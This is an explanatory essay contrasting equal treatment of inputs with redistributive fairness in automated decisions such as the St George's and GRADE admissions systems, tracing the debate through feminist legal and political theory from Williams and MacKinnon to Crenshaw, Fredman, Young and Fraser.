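# Equal treatment or redistribution: two conceptions of fairness in automated decisions, and the feminist arguments behind them

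## What is the difference between treating inputs equally and redistributing outcomes?

An automated decision system is software that makes or guides decisions about people using data about them. Universities use such systems to sort applications, employers to shortlist candidates, banks to decide on loans and public agencies to allocate support. Much of the disagreement about what would make these systems fair is between two conceptions of fairness. Under equal treatment of inputs, people with the same relevant inputs must get the same result, whatever their group. Under redistributive fairness, decisions should shift benefits or burdens to correct historical and structural exclusion, which can mean treating groups differently. Long before such software existed, lawyers and philosophers disagreed about whether equality means applying one rule to everybody or removing the disadvantages people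 start with. Feminist writers have developed much of the argument that one rule is not enough.

### From application form to decision

An early system of this kind ran at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where the vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, began writing a program in the 1970s to do the first sorting of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped to remove the inconsistencies of human selectors so that every applicant would go through the same evaluation. The first sorting mattered a great deal because the school interviewed only about a quarter of its applicants and offered places to roughly 70% of those it interviewed.

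The program's inputs were facts about each applicant, taken from the national university application form. Its target, the outcome Franglen designed it to reproduce, was the grade that the school's own selectors would have given. He studied how they chose and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with theirs. The program computed a score from the inputs, and the school used the score to decide whom to interview. A school that can interview only a quarter of its applicants has to set a threshold, a score that separates the applicants it will interview from those it won't. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

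Sex and race are protected attributes, meaning that the law restricts treating people differently on the basis of them. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Those two inputs served as proxies, which are inputs that are not protected attributes themselves but carry information about one. An applicant could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost three on average. *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reported that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. The Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's race relations law, found the school guilty of discrimination. The program had reproduced the selectors' existing bias against these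 applicants and added none of its own.

Franglen fitted his program by hand, but later systems learn the fit from records. *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes one that the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin used for PhD admissions. Its inputs included grades, test scores, previous universities, letters of recommendation and research area, and its target was whether past committees had admitted the applicant. Training gave each input a weight, and the system turned the weighted sum w·x into a probability of admission, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), and then into a score from 0 to 5 like the ones human reviewers gave. No applicant was admitted or rejected by score alone. Reviewers used the scores to check the very strong and very weak files quickly and spend their time on the borderline ones.

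Waters and Miikkulainen list neither sex nor race among the system's inputs. They do list a number for each university, which the system computed from how often the committee had admitted applicants from there. If earlier committees had undervalued graduates of a women's college, for example, that number would have led the system to undervalue every later applicant from the college, without anyone intending it. Texas Standard reported that the department dropped the system in early 2020.

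### Two audits of one admissions system

Costanza-Chock (2020), in *Design Justice*, a book on how design distributes power, imagines two ways of auditing an admissions algorithm. An auditor who works from equal treatment submits pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's gender, and compares the recommendations (admit, waitlist or decline). If the system recommends admission for the men more often than for the otherwise identical women, by a statistically significant margin, it is biased against women, and its developers must retrain it and repeat the audit. The same method extends to combinations of attributes, but even if race, class, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and citizenship each take just two values, every application needs 64 versions.

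Under what Costanza-Chock calls algorithmic justice, before the audit turns to the applications, the designers must decide what distribution of places would be just. They might want an entering class that mirrors the general population, with about 51% women and proportionate shares by race, class and disability. They might want to correct the skew among current students as fast as possible, by admitting more than a proportionate share of, for example, Latinx applicants to make up for under-admission in previous years. Or they might want to correct for the institution's whole history. Costanza-Chock suggests that this could mean an entire class of women of colour at a university that systematically excluded women and people of colour during its first hundred years.

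An invented example shows how quickly the answers diverge. Suppose a university admits 1,000 students a year to a four-year course, and a group makes up 20% of the population but 10% of every class now enrolled. The university would have to give the group 200 places for the new class to mirror the population, but 500 to bring the whole student body to 20% in a single year, because the three continuing classes contain only 300 of the 800 students required. Now suppose the university had shut the group out for a century, with the same class sizes and population shares throughout. It would have withheld 20,000 places. Admitting a class drawn entirely from the group would restore 800 of them, beyond the 200 places due anyway. Even this most drastic policy would restore only 4% of the withheld places, and someone would still have to decide how many the university should restore.

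Costanza-Chock does not recommend the strongest version for every system. *Design Justice* criticizes designers for never discussing what a just outcome would be, regardless of which answer they would choose. Costanza-Chock also thinks such an approach is highly unlikely to advance in the United States, partly because it would often violate existing antidiscrimination law. Davis and Williams go further in *The Injustice of Fairness* (2026), where they want repair and redress to replace fairness as the foundation of algorithmic ethics.

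The two audits can give opposite results for the same institution. At St George's, 12% of students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. A comparison of intakes would have placed St George's among the better schools, even though submitting the same form under two surnames could have revealed its discrimination immediately. Lowry and Macpherson caution that a school's share of minority students means little without knowing their share among applicants, which nobody recorded at the time.

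### Two readings of "equal inputs"

"Same inputs, same result" covers two requirements that are easily confused. Blindness means the system never receives the protected attribute, *a*, so the decision is a function f(x) of everything else in the file, *x*. Invariance means the system may receive the attribute, but changing it never changes the result, so f(x, a) = f(x, a′) for every applicant and any two values of the attribute.

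A blind system is invariant in this narrow sense because it has no field to alter, but an invariant system need not be blind. A school may record race to check its own decisions and give it no weight in making them. The Commission for Racial Equality recommended a question about racial origin on the national form to make such checks possible. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minorities should require identifying them. Someone who takes equal treatment to mean blindness throughout the process has to object to the question, but someone who takes it to mean invariance can welcome it.

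A harder problem is that *x* often depends on *a*. An applicant of another race might also have had a different surname, birthplace, and perhaps school. The form at St George's had no field for race, so the program was literally blind to it and would have passed an audit that checked only for that field. Yet changing the surname would have lowered the score. An auditor testing for invariance therefore has to decide first whether to vary only a box on the form, the name as well, or the whole education that might have gone differently. The more the auditor varies, the closer a test of equal treatment comes to accounting for the history that redistributive fairness starts from.

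### What there is to redistribute

The word "redistribution" is just as imprecise. All three of Costanza-Chock's answers redistribute favourable decisions. Whoever sets the threshold can do this immediately, but the number of places is fixed, so each extra place for one group leaves one fewer for everyone else. Giving a place to a particular person whom the rule wronged is different. St George's offered places to three applicants it had earlier rejected, and a strict believer in equal treatment could approve, because the offers compensated individuals for a breach of it.

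An institution can instead redistribute supporting resources and leave its selection rule alone. Lowry and Macpherson thought it easy to see why selectors might pass over women, who were more likely to want time off for family commitments. They proposed hospital crèches, which would let women doctors work and also help nurses, without taking a place from any applicant. For overseas doctors with weak English, they similarly proposed better language tests and more help for those who needed to improve.

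The remaining possibility is to redistribute the conditions that produce the inputs. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, uses racial inequality in US college admissions as an example. Black and white students receive very different schooling and so apply with different records, which leaves the admissions office with an unpleasant choice between a uniform standard and special treatment. Green would distribute educational resources more equitably and widen the definition of academic performance beyond the skills that dominant groups usually promote. As the gap in records narrowed, the choice would get easier. He would also lower the stakes by creating more routes to a comfortable life without a degree, which would make rejection less harmful without redistributing college places. Both reforms would take time, and an admissions office could carry out very little of either.

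These distinctions narrow the conflict between the two conceptions. A person can, without inconsistency, insist on identical treatment at the moment of selection and also support heavy spending on crèches and schools. The two conceptions conflict over favourable decisions, where equal treatment forbids giving weight to group membership and redistribution may require it.

### Formal and substantive equality

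The two conceptions rest on two older principles. Formal equality is the principle that like cases are treated alike at the moment of decision. It goes back to Aristotle, who also gave it a proportional version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) explains that if two people have a relevant quality in amounts X and Y, they are due a good in amounts X′ and Y′ such that X/Y = X′/Y′. The entry's summary of this rule, "equal output is demanded with equal input", could almost serve as a software specification.

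The principle of treating like cases alike is incomplete until someone chooses which features make two cases alike, so aristocrats and meritocrats can both accept it. A selector at St George's who sincerely believed that women made less useful doctors could have taken three points off every woman and still, by his own standard, treated like cases alike. Condemning him requires the further judgement that sex is irrelevant to admission. Equal treatment of inputs includes that judgement about groups, in the words "whatever their group", but it leaves open which other inputs are relevant. That choice remains contested. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims explored a learned model that would sort US college applicants on a wide range of factors instead of standardized test scores, which may themselves be biased. Either method can treat identical files identically, but the two can rank different applicants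 highest.

Substantive equality is the principle that law and institutions should remove group disadvantage and hierarchy, even if this requires different treatment. Green takes it largely from the feminist legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who would replace the question of who is like whom with a test of historical disadvantage. The principle is broader than redistributive fairness. The University of Oxford's *A fresh approach to assessing equality in human rights law* summarises how Sandra Fredman, a law professor there, divides it into redistribution, recognition, participation and transformation. Recognition deals with stereotyping, stigma and violence, and participation with whether underrepresented people get a hearing. UN Women's *Gender equality and human rights* lists four very similar elements, including redressing disadvantage and changing social institutions. Someone can therefore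 support substantive equality and doubt that moving a threshold does much to achieve it. Green, for example, explicitly declines to turn the principle into a mathematical model.

Both principles are compatible with the view that everyone matters equally. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished treating people as equals, which means showing them equal concern and respect, from giving them equal treatment. Nearly all contemporary political philosophers agree that people should be treated as equals, but they disagree about when that requires equal treatment.

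### The first-glance case for each

Equal treatment makes decisions predictable. An applicant who knows the rule knows what would change the result, and one who suspects a breach knows what to look for. Because Franglen's rules were written into a program, the Commission had concrete evidence of a kind it never got from the private habits of selectors at other universities. Equal treatment also fits a common idea of desert, that a place should go to the person whose record merits it, regardless of their family's or group's past.

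A flat ban on using group membership also protects people from officials, including those with plausible reasons. A selector might have defended the penalty for foreign names by pointing to doctors with poor English. But the program handled only candidates who applied on the national form, and according to Lowry and Macpherson, all of them would have had a good command of the language. A ban stops that kind of reasoning without anyone having to refute it case by case, whereas allowing the use of group membership for good purposes relies on the same officials to recognise which purposes are good.

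The case for redistribution begins with how the inputs were produced. Green points out that a college that accurately evaluates every applicant by one academic standard satisfies formal equality but still perpetuates racial inequality, because the schooling behind the grades was unequal. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, whom Costanza-Chock quotes, objects to a notion of equality that ignores differences "due to the effects of past discrimination". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) traces a related fallacy to Rousseau's critique of his predecessors: people observe inequalities that institutions have produced, mistake them for natural ones, and then cite them to justify the institutions. A system trained on past admissions can repeat this circular reasoning. Its scores reflect the committee's past preferences, and the next committee's decisions become data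 for the next round of training.

"Unequal histories" can mean two things, and they call for different responses. The grade may be a poor measure of the applicant, since a B from a school with no laboratory may reflect more ability than a B from a school with three. A defender of equal treatment can then agree to include the school's resources among the relevant inputs for applicants of every group. But the grade may also be accurate, because the applicant may know less chemistry after being taught it badly and may be more likely to struggle in the first year. Better measurement does not help this applicant. Equal treatment of inputs leads to a rejection, perhaps with a recommendation to fix the schools, and only a redistributive conception gives the university itself a reason to offer the place.

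## Why do feminist theorists find equal treatment insufficient?

Feminist lawyers in the United States spent much of the 1970s and 1980s on a problem with the same structure as that of the applicant whose school taught chemistry badly. A worker who misses a month because of pregnancy has still missed a month, so an employer who dismisses everyone who misses a month is applying the same rule to all. Both sides of the feminist debate found this inadequate, but they disagreed about whether to give pregnant women a separate rule or change the rule for everyone. Those who wanted a single rule had good reasons to distrust laws written specially for women.

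### Laws that protected women out of their jobs

In Muller v. Oregon (1908), the US Supreme Court upheld a limit on the hours women could work. The judges thought women's disposition would always hold them back from asserting their rights, so protective legislation seemed "necessary to secure a real equality of right". The same phrase could be used to argue for substantive equality. Wendy Williams (1984–85), in *Equality's Riddle*, describes how this reasoning led states to cap women's hours, ban them from night work and close supposedly hazardous occupations to them. An eight-hour day for women alone relieved a real burden, but women lost jobs in workplaces that employed both sexes, and immigrant women lost employment overall. As late as 1948 the Supreme Court let a state keep women from working as bartenders.

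Pregnancy rules followed the same pattern. Some states barred employers from employing women for a period before and after childbirth, usually without guaranteeing that they could return to their jobs. Many states also refused these women unemployment insurance because they presumed the women were unavailable for work. By 1960 many employers fired women who became pregnant.

Williams, who had been counsel in one of the main pregnancy cases, describes the 1970s litigators' strategy as two propositions. The first is that legislators and employers may not use sex as a proxy for another trait, such as strength for a heavy job or economic dependency for alimony, and must use the trait itself. She argues that a dual system of rights inevitably produces hierarchy and treats people as statistical abstractions instead of individuals. The second proposition is that when a neutral rule burdens one sex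 much more than the other, whoever defends the rule should, in appropriate circumstances, have to justify it.

Litigators won important cases by arguing that the law should not use sex as a proxy. In Frontiero v. Richardson (1973), the Supreme Court struck down a military rule that assumed an officer's wife depended on him but made a woman officer prove that her husband depended on her. The assumption may well have been true of most couples at the time, but the litigators objected to treating an individual woman according to an average.

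Dothard v. Rawlinson (1977) shows how the demand for justification works. Alabama set a minimum height and weight for prison guards that would have excluded about 41% of American women and under 1% of men. The state could not show that the job required these minimums, so the Court struck them down for everyone. Williams thought this was the right remedy. If Alabama had kept the minimums for men only, a small man could have objected that if a small woman could do the job, so could he. Yet in the same case the Court let Alabama exclude women from guard posts in close contact with inmates of men's prisons because they might be raped, so women still lost jobs for the sake of their protection. In her 1980s essay *Difference and Dominance*, Catharine MacKinnon accused the judges of taking the viewpoint of "the reasonable rapist".

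Feminist "equal treatment" therefore required more than equal treatment of inputs. An employer who applied Alabama's height rule identically to every applicant would treat inputs equally but, in Williams's view, would still have to justify the rule.

### The split over pregnancy

California ran a disability fund that paid part of the wages of people temporarily unable to work. It covered hair transplants, skiing accidents and prostate operations, among other things, but excluded pregnancy. In Geduldig v. Aiello (1974) the Supreme Court found no sex discrimination in this. Colker's *Pregnant Men* quotes the majority opinion, which accepted that only women can become pregnant but denied that every rule about pregnancy is therefore a rule about sex. The judges compared pregnant people with everyone else, a group that included many women. Congress rejected this reasoning for employment in the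 Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978, which requires employers to treat pregnant workers like others "similar in their ability or inability to work".

The Act did not help Tamara Buley much. The Miller-Wohl Company hired her in Montana on 1 August 1979 and fired her on 27 August, after severe morning sickness made her miss four or five shifts. The company gave nobody paid sick leave in the first year, so it could say it had treated her like any other sick employee. But Montana law required reasonable leave for pregnancy, and the company sued to have that law struck down as preferential treatment. According to *The Miller-Wohl Controversy* (Krieger and Cooney, 1983), most of the lawyers who had drafted and lobbied for the federal Act held that equality meant equal treatment and that Montana's law departed from it.

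Krieger and Cooney defended the law granting leave to pregnant workers. If no one gets leave, they argued, a man can become a father and keep his job, but a woman with a difficult pregnancy may lose hers. In their view, the leave gives women no advantage over men because it removes a burden that no man bears, and women need it to compete with men on equal terms.

Williams agreed that the need was real but thought the special rule a bad way to meet it. She argued that it gave employers a reason to avoid hiring women who might become pregnant. It also turned colleagues without leave against those who had it, when they might have pressed together for leave for all. And it revived the idea that women's reproductive role entitles the state to single them out, which employers were already using to bar fertile women from jobs with chemical hazards. Her sharper objection was that Krieger and Cooney,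 like the majority in Geduldig, pictured women as men plus pregnancy, and disagreed with the judges only about whether to compensate for the pregnancy. Williams wanted to redefine the typical worker as someone who will sometimes be physically unable to work. Under Miller-Wohl's policy, a new employee vomiting because of chemotherapy could also lose her job. Williams therefore argued that Montana's leave should cover every disabled worker, and that leave to look after a baby should be open to fathers.

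Each side later won something. In January 1987 the Supreme Court upheld California's similar pregnancy-leave law in a case about a bank receptionist, Lillian Garland. Vogel recounts the case in a chapter also called *Equality's Riddle*. Julie Novkov, in the N.Y.U. Review of Law & Social Change, treats it as the model of preferential treatment and the 1991 Johnson Controls case as the model of equal treatment. In Johnson Controls, the Court stopped a battery manufacturer from excluding fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, the kind of exclusion Williams had warned about. In 1993 Congress required larger employers to give both men and women twelve weeks of leave for medical and family reasons. This was close to Williams's design, except that the leave is unpaid, and Siegel, in the William & Mary Law Review, points out that unpaid leave is of little use to many low-wage workers.

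Later evidence seems to weaken Williams's prediction that a general rule would spare women the disadvantage in hiring that a special rule creates. In a 1994 study, the economist Jonathan Gruber examined laws, including the Pregnancy Discrimination Act, that made health insurance cover childbirth as fully as other conditions. He found that much of the cost came out of the wages of the group most likely to use the coverage. An employer who can predict which workers will use a general benefit can shift its cost onto them, much as with a special benefit.

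*Strange Bedfellows at Work*, a history of sex discrimination law, shows that the business lobby argued against pregnancy benefits using the same liberal individualism that feminists used to argue for equal treatment. Some feminists still argue for general rules. *Accommodating Pregnancy*, a law review article written after the Supreme Court declined to read a duty of accommodation into the 1978 Act, warns that rights specific to pregnancy endanger women's long-term equality at work, though Congress went on to create such a right in 2022.

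### Why should a woman have to resemble a man?

MacKinnon thought both camps were answering the wrong question. She argues that when a court applies Aristotle's rule to the sexes, it measures likeness against men. Men's health needs define insurance coverage, she writes, and men's usual life course defines what employers expect of a career. A woman can then claim equal treatment where she already resembles a man and ask for a special benefit where she differs, but both claims measure her against him. The rule thus works best for women who have managed to build a life like a man's, at least on paper. MacKinnon calls them the least of sex discrimination's victims, and adds that there will be fewer of them as a society becomes more unequal, so equal treatment will help fewer women.

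One of MacKinnon's examples is a job that nobody can do while also being the main carer of a small child. An employer may offer it to men and women on the same terms. MacKinnon argues that the employer already took sex into account when it designed the job, so people who object that it shuts out mothers are not asking the employer to start doing so. Another example is divorce. If courts award custody partly by income, fathers look like better parents because men earn more. She cites a finding that women's standard of living fell by 73% in the year after divorce while men's rose by 42%. Those figures were wrong. When the sociologist Richard Peterson reanalysed the data in 1996, he found a fall of 27% and a rise of 10%. The gap is much smaller, but her argument depends only on women faring worse than men after divorce, which the corrected figures still show.

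She confessed "a sincere affection" for equal treatment and credited it with getting women into universities, professions, blue-collar jobs and the military. But she observed that men had brought almost all the sex discrimination cases that succeeded at the Supreme Court.

MacKinnon proposes replacing the test of sameness with a test of hierarchy, which asks whether a practice helps keep women subordinate to men. Applied to Buley, this test doesn't require deciding whether morning sickness is like an ulcer. A rule under which women lose their jobs when they have children fails the test because it helps keep them poorer and more dependent than men. The test can also distinguish Montana's law from the one in Muller, which a simple preference for special treatment cannot do. Both laws single women out, but Montana's kept a woman in her job, while the one in Muller limited the work women could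 take.

Williams objected to proposals of this kind on the grounds that judges would apply the test, and most judges do not see the hierarchy. She cites Parham v. Hughes (1979), about a law that let unmarried mothers, but not unmarried fathers, sue over the wrongful death of their child. Justice Stewart asked whether the law rested on generalisations that would demean the people affected, but it never seems to have occurred to him that presuming fathers indifferent to their children's deaths might demean anyone. A flat presumption against sex classifications would have required less insight from him. This seems a serious objection to the hierarchy test as an instruction to courts. It is a much weaker objection to MacKinnon's account of what is wrong with the male standard, which Williams largely shared.

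Mahoney (1993), in *Whiteness and Women, in Practice and Theory*, also objects that defining womanhood by what men do to women makes it hard to see how women act for themselves and how being white benefits some of them.

### Noticing and ignoring

Martha Minow, another American legal scholar, explained why this argument kept returning to the same points. In *Making All the Difference* (1990), she describes a "dilemma of difference", in which ignoring a difference and acknowledging it can both entrench the disadvantage that goes with it. Suppose a school has pupils who speak only Chinese. If it teaches them in English like everyone else, they can't follow the lessons, but putting them in a separate class marks them as a problem and cuts them off from the other pupils.

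Minow traces the dilemma to assumptions that people rarely state. They locate difference in the unusual person, when it is a relation between that person and a norm, and they treat existing arrangements as natural. Without those assumptions, changing the setting becomes another option. In 1982 the Supreme Court sided with a school that had refused a sign-language interpreter to Amy Rowley, a deaf child. Minow suggests that the teacher could have taught the whole class to sign. Williams's proposal to redefine the typical worker takes the same approach.

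This option is not always available. A school can teach everyone to sign, but St George's could not have interviewed everyone, no matter how it changed its form. When there is not enough of a good for everyone, someone still has to choose whether to ignore a difference or acknowledge it.

Patricia Hill Collins argues against ignoring race. In the second edition of *Black Feminist Thought* (2000), she treats schools, housing, employers and courts as parts of one system that people move through. If one discriminates against people, they reach the next with worse records. A colour-blind rule at the next institution then treats the effects of discrimination as facts about the individual. Because the rule never mentions race, the outcome looks like a fair measure of merit, so the hierarchy can continue without anyone having to defend it. The argument holds only where earlier discrimination has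 affected the rule's inputs, but in those cases applying the rule more consistently does not correct for it.

### Three lawsuits and an intersection

Kimberlé Crenshaw objects that people who compare groups usually compare the wrong ones. Her *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) examines three employment cases that Black women brought. In one, General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964. When it later laid off workers by seniority during a recession, all the Black women it had hired after 1970 lost their jobs, and five of them sued. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had employed women before 1964, though those women were white. It dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another lawsuit. It would not let the plaintiffs combine their race and sex claims because it feared creating a "super-remedy" and opening the way to endless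 new protected classes.

In Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, the court treated Black women as too different from other women. Moore had statistics showing a large gap between men and women in supervisory jobs. Because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, the court doubted that she could represent white women and did not let her represent all the company's women. That left her with figures for Black women alone, and there were so few of them that promoting just two would have produced the expected number of supervisors. The numbers were too small to support a statistical case.

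Two Black women who sued Travenol, a pharmaceutical company, proved extensive racial discrimination. But the court had allowed them to represent only Black women, so Black men received none of the back pay and seniority it awarded.

Crenshaw recognizes that her argument could seem inconsistent, because she objects both when courts treat Black women the same as others and when they treat them differently. Her thesis of intersectionality is that discrimination can reach a person from several directions, like traffic at an intersection. A Black woman may suffer the discrimination that white women face, the discrimination that Black men face, both together, or a kind that only Black women face. Courts missed this because they took white women as the standard victims of sexism and Black men as the standard victims of racism. Crenshaw compares the law to a hatch in the ceiling of a crowded basement.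 It admits only people who can say that they would already be upstairs if not for a single disadvantage, so people with several disadvantages stay below.

Someone who believes in equal treatment can accept a good part of this. A company that hires white women and Black men but refuses Black women is treating applicants with the same relevant inputs differently, and the court should have said so. The seniority rule is harder to fault on those grounds. General Motors laid people off by date of hire, and no Black woman could have a hire date from 1955, because the company would not have hired her then. The dates were accurate, and the rule treated people with the same date equally. Anyone who objects to the layoffs has to object to letting a past exclusion determine a present input.

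### One core or four dimensions?

Fredman (2016), in *Substantive Equality Revisited*, argues that no single principle is enough to replace or supplement equal treatment. She begins by pointing out that treating everyone equally badly still counts as equal treatment, as Buley's case also shows. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its four swimming pools for white people and its one pool for Black people, the city closed its public pools. The Supreme Court accepted this identical treatment in 1971.

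Fredman instead proposes a framework with four dimensions: redistribution, recognition, participation and transformation. Transformation means accommodating difference and changing structures. No dimension has a fixed priority. Where they conflict, an assessor should look for a solution that respects them all, so that protecting people's dignity, for example, does not come at the expense of redressing their disadvantage. Fredman is explicit that the framework is a way of evaluating laws and practices, not a definition of equality. She applies it to conditional welfare payments for poor families, which often go to mothers provided that their children attend school and clinics. The money reduces disadvantage, but the conditions may reinforce the idea that looking after children is women's work.

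MacKinnon replied in the same journal, and the exchange ran into 2017. She argued that hierarchy is the core of inequality. In her view, hierarchy produces poverty, stigma and silence, so listing them without it leaves out what connects them. MacKinnon (2020) restates the position, describing hierarchy as the opposite of equality and difference as something hierarchy helps to create. Fredman answered that power matters in all four dimensions, but that naming hierarchy is not enough to work out what to look for or what to do when two remedies conflict.

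MacKinnon's and Fredman's accounts serve partly different purposes. MacKinnon's single principle, hierarchy, explains why sex is an equality problem and height as such is not, which Fredman's list of four harms cannot do alone. It also guards against settling for too little. Kendra Strauss, whose work is introduced in *Elusive equalities*, notes that equal pay for the same job leaves the hierarchy of wages between jobs unchanged. Fredman's list is more useful to an official assessing a benefit scheme, who needs more than the word "hierarchy". Her pluralism also fits court practice better. The comparative study *Equality and its discontents* finds four models of equality in judicial practice and argues that the best one depends on the society and the institutions around the court. MacKinnon could accept this as evidence of what judges can work with and still say that they have misunderstood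 inequality.

### When nobody is deciding

These arguments grew out of disputes with employers, legislators and judges. Only some of the arguments depend on the motives those people had.

A seniority layoff sorts employees by hire date and cuts the list at a certain point, which a short computer program can do. Crenshaw's criticism of the General Motors layoffs therefore applies unchanged to software, and so does most of MacKinnon's argument. She writes that the deepest problems of sex inequality require no intentionally discriminatory acts and "merely require the status quo to be maintained". Suppose a hiring system's target is five years of unbroken service. Even if changing the sex on an application left its score the same, the system would still favour people who had someone else at home to look after the children. Her hierarchy test can't be applied using an application file alone, because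 the file contains no information about who dominates whom in society, so a person has to judge the system from outside.

Writing a rule as code also makes Crenshaw's point about the "but for" test exact. If a system rejects anyone who is Black or a woman, an auditor who changes only the race on a Black woman's file still gets a rejection, because she is a woman. Changing only her sex also gets a rejection, because the file then describes a Black man. Either test alone would lead the auditor to conclude that the attribute made no difference. If a system rejects only Black women, an auditor who tests for sex bias with white women's files and for race bias with Black men's files will find no bias, much as the court found none when it looked at General Motors' white women. Testing Costanza-Chock's 64 versions of each application would reveal the bias in both systems.

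Other arguments depend mostly on how people react when they learn about the decision. In Minow's example, a separate class carries a stigma because teachers and pupils know who is in it, and the resentment Williams feared comes from colleagues who know who gets leave. A program that used different thresholds for different groups might cause neither stigma nor resentment if nobody knew about it, but then nobody could challenge it. Collins's point that a neutral rule makes its results look deserved also depends on the audience, and applicants may find a computed score harder to argue with than a selector's opinion.

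Williams's worry about hiring applies even without an employer who wants to save money. If a company trains a system to predict what each new employee will cost, and mothers have cost more because only they received leave, the system will learn to give lower scores to women of a certain age, or to whatever inputs serve as proxies for them, whether or not any manager wants this.

Of the arguments for equal treatment, the distrust of protective officials applies least well to automated decisions. A program has no opinion about a woman's proper place, although the outcome it is trained to predict may reflect the opinions of people who did, as the selectors' grades did at St George's. The objection to judging individuals by group statistics applies better than Williams and her colleagues could have expected. They wanted employers to test strength instead of inferring it from sex. An employer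 who uses a predictive system still judges an applicant by what happened to other people with similar records, even if the system never receives her sex. Applied strictly, their objection would require the employer to give her the strength test.

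## Do feminist theories of justice favour redistribution?

A theorist can reject formal equality without wanting to move jobs, places or loans from one group to another. MacKinnon objected to hierarchy, and Fredman counted redistribution as only one of four dimensions of equality. The feminist philosophers Iris Marion Young, Nancy Fraser and Elizabeth Anderson wrote about redistribution at length. They all wanted income and work to be distributed far more equally than they were in the United States. But none of them thought that correcting unequal outcomes would be enough, and they gave different accounts of what else was wrong.

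### Young against the distributive paradigm

Young (1990), in *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, describes an Ohio city where a major employer announces that it will close its plant after decades of operation. The citizens are outraged that a company can put half the city out of work without consulting anyone. They snicker at talk of compensation. They have lost jobs and money, but they object above all to a private firm having the right to make such a decision.

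Young uses "distributive paradigm" to mean the habit of treating justice as the proper sharing out of benefits and burdens. People who think this way compare what each person has but seldom examine the institutions that produced the distribution, so they overlook who makes the decisions, how a society divides up its work, and whose culture it treats as normal. Young also thinks they misdescribe power when they count it among the goods to share out. A manager's power consists in other people's readiness to do as she says, and she loses it if they stop, so she doesn't own it the way she owns money.

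A defender of distribution could reply that a law giving the workers half the votes on the company's board would distribute power well enough. That seems right about votes, but someone who compares only the incomes of the city's residents will propose compensation and won't consider how the board's votes are divided.

Young did not oppose redistribution. She thought the first priority was to provide basic goods to people in severe deprivation, and she defended affirmative action. But she objected that both sides of the affirmative action debate argued over who should get the few good jobs and took for granted that most jobs would be bad. She also doubted that employers could measure merit neutrally. She argued that, for most jobs, deciding what counts as good work involves value judgements, so the people affected should set the criteria democratically. Neither equal treatment nor a redistribution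 of positions settles who should set those criteria.

### Five kinds of oppression

Young's *Five Faces of Oppression*, a chapter of the same book, divides oppression into exploitation, marginalization, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. Any one of these is enough to make a group oppressed. Young used a list because she thought no single definition fitted every oppressed group, and because radicals had wasted years arguing over whose oppression was most basic.

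Exploitation is a steady transfer of the results of one group's work to benefit another. Young applies the term to Marx's wage workers, to women whose unpaid care frees men for other work, and to hotel and restaurant staff whose service raises the status of the guests. Giving the exploited group more goods doesn't stop the transfer, which soon recreates the old distribution.

Marginalization happens to people whom the labour market cannot or will not use, including many old and disabled people. Welfare payments relieve their poverty, but Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young's Five Faces of Oppression* (2023) explains that, in Young's view, people who depend on the state for survival often have to give up privacy and individual choice to the officials who administer the payments. Even a pensioner with enough to live on can suffer from having nothing useful to do.

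Powerless people take orders and rarely give them. Professionals can develop their skills over a career, have some control over their working day, and are treated with respect outside work as well. Young observes that nonprofessionals often try to look professional when they ask for a loan.

Cultural imperialism means that a dominant group treats its own experience as universal, stereotypes other groups as deviant and largely ignores their views. Violence becomes a form of oppression when members of a group know that strangers may attack them simply for belonging to it, and society tolerates such attacks.

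Money helps with more of these problems than Young's emphasis suggests. A woman with savings of her own can leave a violent husband or a job where everyone orders her about. But unless the institutions change, someone has to keep providing the money.

### Injustice without a wrongdoer

*Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011, five years after Young's death, begins with the invented case of Sandy, a single mother of two who must leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She works in a suburban shopping mall and can't afford to live near it, and the wait for a housing subsidy is two years. She finds a small flat from which she can drive to work, and spends her savings on the down payment for a car. Then the landlord asks for three months' rent as a deposit. Sandy doesn't have it, so she and her children may become homeless.

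Sandy's situation can arise without anyone breaking a law or treating her badly. Young calls her position a structural injustice, meaning that institutions and norms together put a large group of people at risk of deprivation or domination while widening the opportunities of others. The details of Sandy's case are bad luck, but anyone with a low wage, children and few savings runs a similar risk.

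Lawyers usually hold the person whose act caused the harm responsible. Young kept that approach for cases with a culprit. Where there is none, she argued, everyone whose actions contribute to the harmful process shares a responsibility to change it. They needn't feel guilty, because the responsibility concerns what they do next. They can meet it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on their power over the process, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organize with others. Sandy shares the responsibility too, since few people have a greater interest in change.

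In a foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that people who neglect such a responsibility for years must eventually deserve blame. Otherwise they could put it off forever without doing anything wrong. The objection is convincing, but Young could accept it and keep most of her account. A more practical difficulty is that when so many people share a responsibility, no single landlord or lender has a definite task.

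Young's account also shifts attention away from the size of past wrongs. According to *Key Thinker*, Oxford University Press's short introduction to her work, reparations may acknowledge past injustices, but people must also examine how present processes marginalize particular groups. On this view, a university that restored every place it had ever withheld would still have to find out what keeps applicants away now.

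### Fraser's two kinds of remedy

A grant for the deposit would have housed Sandy, but the next tenant without savings would have needed one too. Fraser (1995), in *From Redistribution to Recognition?*, calls this kind of remedy affirmative because it corrects unequal outcomes without changing the arrangements that generate them. Transformative remedies correct the outcomes by restructuring those arrangements.

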